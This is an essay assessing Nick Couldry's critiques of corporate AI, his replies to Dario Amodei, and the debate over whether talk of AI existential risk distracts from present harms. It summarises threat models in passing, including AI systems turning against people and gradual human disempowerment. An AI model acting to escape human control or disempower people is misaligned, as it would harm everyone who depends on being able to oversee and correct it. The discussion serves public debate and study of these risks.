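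He makes a similar point about water when discussing Sweden, which he says has in effect declared access to ChatGPT a basic right for every citizen and child. He argues that no sensible state would give everyone water before checking that it was safe. The principle is sound, but he overstates the Swedish case. In November 2024 a government-appointed AI commission recommended free public access to AI tools, and in 2025 the Stockholm company Sana led a private scheme that offered them free to students, teachers and public employees. Neither made access a right, and neither was specifically about ChatGPT. Estonia would have been a better example, because its government agreed with OpenAI in 2025 to bring a version of ChatGPT into upper secondary schools, starting with about 20,000 pupils.

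### The United States and China

Couldry thinks companies could not set these terms without governments' help. *Data colonialism comes home to the US* (Couldry and Mejias, 2025) discusses the early weeks of the Department of Government Efficiency, the team through which Elon Musk sought access to federal agencies' databases. It says that Musk's alliance with President Trump might look shocking but "makes absolute sense within colonial history". The East India Company, for example, both traded and governed. Couldry and Mejias added that "surveillance capitalism" no longer explained events, because the point was "not merely to make money by tracking what users do". Harvard's Berkman Klein Center quotes both passages.

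They were right that this was different from advertising. People must give the state their tax and benefit data, and whoever can search those records gains power over individuals, whether or not anyone makes a profit. The essay's forecast about Musk and Trump was less accurate, since Musk left the government in May 2025 and publicly fell out with Trump within days. In Bremen, Couldry described a broader alliance of the large technology companies with both the administration and the military, which doesn't depend on one friendship. He also said that American tariffs were limiting what the European Union, India and Brazil could do to regulate AI.

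Couldry's view of China is more generous than readers of *Data Grab* might expect. He still counts China as a colonial power in data, with its own large platforms and with influence in Africa, Asia and Latin America through the cloud services and infrastructure it supplies. He says its companies perfected the Western model of tracking people to predict what they want to see. But he credits its government with understanding early that platforms would redesign society, and with acting on it. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, has limited children under 14 to forty minutes a day since 2021. Couldry believes Chinese policy begins with the social consequences of a technology, and he thinks that is the right place to start. He calls China's plan for spreading AI through society intelligent, though he would not choose it for the West.

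Couldry's praise is fair as far as the forty minutes go. But a government that considers social consequences also decides which ones count, and in China those include whether people can organise against it. Couldry and Mejias have called for "public control" of data use, and a state that manages society through data meets that standard no better than Meta does. His partial praise would be easier to accept if he said more about how the public could overrule the planners.

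### Remedies

Couldry's most specific proposal is to ban the social media business models that exploit and steer people's attention. He makes it in *Social media age bans will fail because they are not radical enough* (Couldry, 2026), where he calls age limits a half-measure. A parliament could debate such a ban, but it would have to decide whether to cover all advertising based on tracking or only some of it. Couldry also recommends non-profit alternatives such as Mastodon, an ad-free network of independently run servers. The reviewer in CASS's *The Space of the World* wonders how such projects can survive against companies that spend millions on marketing.

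The ban would not transfer easily to AI, where companies earn much of their money from subscriptions and licences. It would matter more if advertising spread. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026.

His advice on AI itself is more general. He wants societies to slow down and decide what role AI should have in schools before the products arrive there. He would give countries and local communities more power to negotiate over infrastructure, contracts and the use of data. He also thinks companies should not collect some data at all, including data about how people are with their families and friends. In Bremen he asked teachers to resist, researchers to define which uses of AI are useful, and citizens to defend the university as a place of dialogue. He did not think governments could do this alone and called for consumers and civic groups to mobilise. On Bluesky Couldry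 wrote "Resisting AI is in OUR hands!" in response to academics who had gone back to printed books and handwritten exams.

A teacher could act on that last suggestion right away, but a minister would find it harder to act on "decelerate", because Couldry does not say which products should wait, how long, or what evidence would end the delay. The Turkish experiment suggests one possible rule, that schools should buy only tools that have passed a test of what pupils can do afterwards without them. *Making data colonialism liveable* (Couldry and Mejias, 2019) called for something closer to ordinary reform, "a new legal and regulatory order" to make the system's injustices bearable. That aim is surprisingly modest, given that Couldry and Mejias compare the system to the conquest of the Americas.

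Technology may solve some of the problems that he wants politics to solve. Companies including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have released models that anyone can download. A school that runs one on its own machines sends no pupils' questions to the developer, can alter the model's behaviour and can keep using it if the developer changes its prices. This addresses much of the complaint about prompts and some of the one about control. It doesn't help the songwriter, whose work was still used to train the model, and a pupil can become as dependent on a free model as on a paid one. The developers are also still large companies, which can stop releasing new versions at any time.

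Publicly funded models come closer to what Couldry wants. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with published weights and documented training data. Its developers respected website owners' requests to keep their material out of AI training, including requests made after the material had been collected. They could do that because they had no product to sell, and Couldry makes roughly the same point about social media.

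## His view of AI safety debates and predicted futures

Couldry mostly discusses what companies are doing with AI now and says very little about what AI might do later. He does not seem to have said publicly whether he thinks AI could cause human extinction. When Alves and Morato asked him about the coming decades, he talked about an "intensely concentrated oligarchy of profitable extraction" and how people might resist it, but did not mention AGI. He once wrote on Bluesky that AI brings in new definitions of "risk management" and that we should not accept them, but he did not say which ones he meant.

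Couldry states his view most clearly in an aside in his Bremen keynote. According to Bruns, who blogged the talk live, Couldry said that societies are changing what they count as expertise and knowledge with "hardly any debate", because attention is on "faraway and possibly unattainable visions" of AGI. The quoted words are Bruns's and may not be exactly Couldry's. Bruns also reports him saying that the conflict between business and human values concerns everyday uses of AI, not "promised" AGI.

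The words "visions" and "promised" fit the advertising of AGI at least as well as they fit warnings about it. Couldry may have been complaining about hype. If so, readers who count him among the critics of AI safety are adding something he didn't say. He also described three prominent visions of AI to the Bremen audience: an engine of progress, a servant of humanity rather than corporations, and an extractive corporate technology. He said these mostly represent American perspectives, so it is odd that the list omits AI as a threat to human survival.

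He does take other predicted catastrophes seriously. He told Alves and Morato that the main argument of *The Space of the World* is about climate change, which people cannot confront without more solidarity than commercial social media allow. He ended the Bremen talk by quoting the mathematician Norbert Wiener on the need to imagine where new technologies may lead. The line comes from a 1960 essay in which Wiener also warned that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. AI safety researchers such as Stuart Russell treat that warning as an early statement of the problem they work on.

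### Two replies to Dario Amodei

Couldry has engaged most directly with predicted futures in his two replies to Amodei. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is about what could go right with AI, and describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of AI systems that are each better than Nobel prize winners in most fields. Amodei argued that they could achieve fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology in five to ten years, and he extended the forecast to mental health, poverty, government and work. He disliked the term AGI because he thought it had too many science fiction associations, and he said that most people underestimate both the benefits and the risks of AI.

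Kessler and Couldry replied to Amodei that December. LSE's summary of their post ends with the question "Is this the future we want?" Amodei could fairly say that he had answered it, since few people would vote against curing diseases, but the reply is more convincing on who gets to decide. Amodei had written that market forces made the development of AI and many of its benefits seem inevitable, but that people could still change the risks. This gives the public a say over the dangers but not over whether to have the technology, or in what form. Kessler and Couldry want people to be able to ask what the technology is for. Kessler has also written alone about longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority, and his conclusions should not be attributed to Couldry.

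Amodei's second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), is about what could go wrong with AI. In its 20,000 words (Kahn 2026), he sorts the dangers into five groups: AI systems that turn against people, individuals who use AI to build weapons such as engineered viruses, governments or companies that use it to seize power, mass unemployment, and the side effects of very fast change. He lists AI companies among those who might seize power, and admits that this is awkward for the head of one to say.

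Couldry's reply, published around June 2026, took up the line in Amodei's essay that "we simply need" to separate self-worth from economic value. According to Goodman, Couldry discusses the social consequences of people losing work to AI and the possibilities for resistance. The word "simply" is hard to defend, because a job also gives people an income and some bargaining power, which a change of attitude can't replace. But Amodei did say that society might handle the transition badly, and he proposed progressive taxation to deal with the concentration of wealth.

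The second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is also inconsistent about inevitability, in a way that helps Couldry's case. Amodei warns against "doomerism", including the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling. Yet he describes the coming transition itself as "turbulent and inevitable", in a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026). Couldry objects to the inevitability claim because people make it come true by believing it, reasoning that Amodei accepts for doom but not for the technology.

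Amodei's reason for the difference is competition. He argued that if one company stopped, others would build the same systems nearly as fast, and that if every democracy stopped, authoritarian states would carry on. Some other critics of this argument worry far more about extinction than Couldry appears to. One of them, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, complains in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei ends by affirming "his commitment to racing" on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless.

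### Does talk of AGI distract people?

Other critics have made a stronger version of Couldry's complaint, known as the distraction argument. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the argument out in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

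- it increases hype and investment;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation;
- it lets companies frame public discussion around future risks;
- it leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does now. The conclusion follows from the two premises.

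The third effect is the only one Couldry comes close to asserting. In Bremen he urged researchers to track the "pervasive power of corporate discourse", but he connected that power with the AI features in everyday software, not with warnings of extinction. His own claim resembles the conclusion, but it concerns AGI rather than existential risk. It assumes that if people talked less about AGI, they would talk more about who counts as an expert. Bruns records no argument for this assumption, and Couldry has elsewhere explained the limited debate differently. He has said that people are uneasy about AI but mostly say so in private, because corporations, and often governments, don't want the argument in public. If he is right, debate would stay limited even if nobody mentioned AGI.

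Couldry's claim of "hardly any debate" is also an exaggeration. Four months before the keynote, newspapers in many countries covered an MIT experiment by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues on brain activity in people who wrote essays with ChatGPT. Schools and universities have argued about cheating and lost skills since 2022. His claim is more defensible if he means only the slower change in who has authority inside institutions, which rarely makes the news.

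On the first of the four effects, Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused this. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then alarmed people. On the second, they point out that academics, politicians and civil society groups signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk alongside the executives. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks, but the paper's point about ChatGPT is still sensible.

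The best experimental evidence comes from three survey experiments that Hoes and Gilardi ran in 2024 and reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The 10,800 participants were mostly American, and the rest were British. One group read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, a second read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter.

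The catastrophic headlines raised people's estimate of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophic headlines did rate the impact of immediate harms about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale, which pointed towards distraction. But this difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and no such effect appeared in the larger third experiment.

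This is good evidence that frightening headlines don't crowd out people's other worries. It is less relevant to Couldry's remark, because the immediate harms in the study were ones such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, and someone can worry about all of those without noticing a change in what counts as knowledge. Participants could also rate every harm as worrying, while a parliament has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, saying that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

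Erich Grunewald had looked for evidence of that wider kind in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. He considered new policies, web searches, the social media followings of AI ethics advocates, funding for groups that work on present harms, and the history of environmentalism. He found some reason to think that attention to existential risk had not taken attention or money away from current harms, though he said none of the five was conclusive. Such evidence is hard to interpret because nobody knows how much attention present harms would have received otherwise. For example, a charity's income can rise in a year when AI is in the news and still be lower than it would have been without the talk of extinction.

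Britain offers an example for the other side. The government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, largely out of concern about the most capable future systems. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A public body with a limited budget thus put severe risks ahead of some present harms. But other British regulators still deal with discrimination, and by 2025 the government was at least as concerned with economic growth as with the risk of extinction, so it is hard to attribute the decision to talk of existential risk.

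Some critics of the AI industry now use companies' warnings against them instead of dismissing the warnings. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *AI's existential crisis*, argue that when AI companies warn of existential risks from their own technology, the public that funds it should demand more than promises of economic growth. This argument would suit Couldry, who could remain agnostic about extinction and still ask why a company that believes the technology is dangerous should set the terms for its development.

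### How far away is AGI?

Couldry's aside depends on AGI being "faraway", and the evidence for that has weakened since he spoke. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, the month of Couldry's keynote. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research, so advances in AI may speed up further advances.

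A well-specified task has a clear standard for success, such as a program passing its tests. Deciding what a school is for lacks a clear standard, so METR's estimate does not show that AI will soon match people at nearly all intellectual tasks. But anyone who now calls AGI distant needs to argue for it, and Bruns's report contains no such argument.

"Possibly unattainable" is a safer claim, but it doesn't justify changing the subject. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper that takes the *Nature* editorial as one of its cases, defends the basic risk-management principle that the worse an outcome would be, the more unlikely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Such guesses are rough, but an engineer who thought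 a bridge had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing would close it, and nobody would accuse her of neglecting smaller repairs.

Couldry's argument would lose little without the word "faraway." If AI improves faster, it will also more quickly change who counts as an expert, which makes his main concern more urgent. METR's report even supports him in one respect, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but a private company still decided how much the public could learn about a change that affects everyone.

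### Where safety researchers share his concerns

The contrast between distant catastrophe and present corporate power also leaves out a growing body of work connecting the two. Of this work, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is the closest to Couldry's. Most of its authors work on AI safety, and it describes an existential risk that could arise without a sudden takeover or an AI with a plan.

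They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because these systems depended on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to make it and pass it on. This gives ordinary people leverage, because they can strike, refuse to pay or stop listening. As AI takes over these roles, that leverage shrinks, even if each replacement looks sensible to whoever makes it. The paper compares the result to states that live on oil revenue, which have less need to please their citizens than states that live on taxes. The three systems can also make each other worse, for instance when companies that no longer need many workers use their wealth to influence laws that might have protected those workers.

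Much of this resembles Couldry's view that people are giving up something important through ordinary, willing use of convenient products. But Couldry expects corporations to end up in control, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that eventually nobody will, not even the corporations' owners, because any company or country that keeps humans in its decisions will lose to those that don't. If they are right, taking AI away from Big Tech would not be enough, because a publicly owned model that did everyone's thinking would leave citizens with just as little leverage.

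The economist Carvalho makes a similar connection, starting from corporate power. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), he explores the risk that human-level AGI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. He also complains that fears of "malicious superintelligence and killer robots" have overshadowed political and economic risks, which resembles the distraction argument. But in his account AGI would make corporate power so dangerous that someone worried about oligarchy has good reason to pay attention to it.

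Others start from AI's effects on people's minds. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that cognitive overload, which includes information overload and manipulation by algorithms, links near-term harms to long-term risks. A public that can't think clearly about AI is unlikely to govern it well. *The Adolescence is Already Here*, a forum reply to Amodei, largely agrees with him about the dangers but says today's models are already subtly changing how people think and decide. Its author admits to relying on observation rather than measurement.

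### Two reasons to slow down

By late 2026 Couldry and Amodei both wanted companies to slow down, but they meant different things by it. In January Amodei had thought it untenable to slow the technology substantially. In September he called for a slowdown, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed a law to bring one about. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

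Amodei wants time to check whether the most powerful systems are safe before they speed up research further. Couldry wants societies to have time to decide what AI should do in places such as schools, which is part of what he means by a better social contract. Neither policy would achieve the other's aim, because a 90-day wait inside Anthropic would not stop a school from buying a chatbot, and keeping chatbots out of a country's classrooms would not delay the next model.

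Amodei's proposal still supports Couldry's general case, because an executive who asks for a law to set the pace of AI has accepted that the pace is a political choice. But it weakens one part of the distraction argument, the claim that executives warn of catastrophe so that they can regulate themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, was still suspicious of the motives behind the plan and dismissed it as "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. Couldry has very different politics, but he would also have reason to ask Amodei who, apart from the companies and the government, would have a say in what happens during those 90 days.
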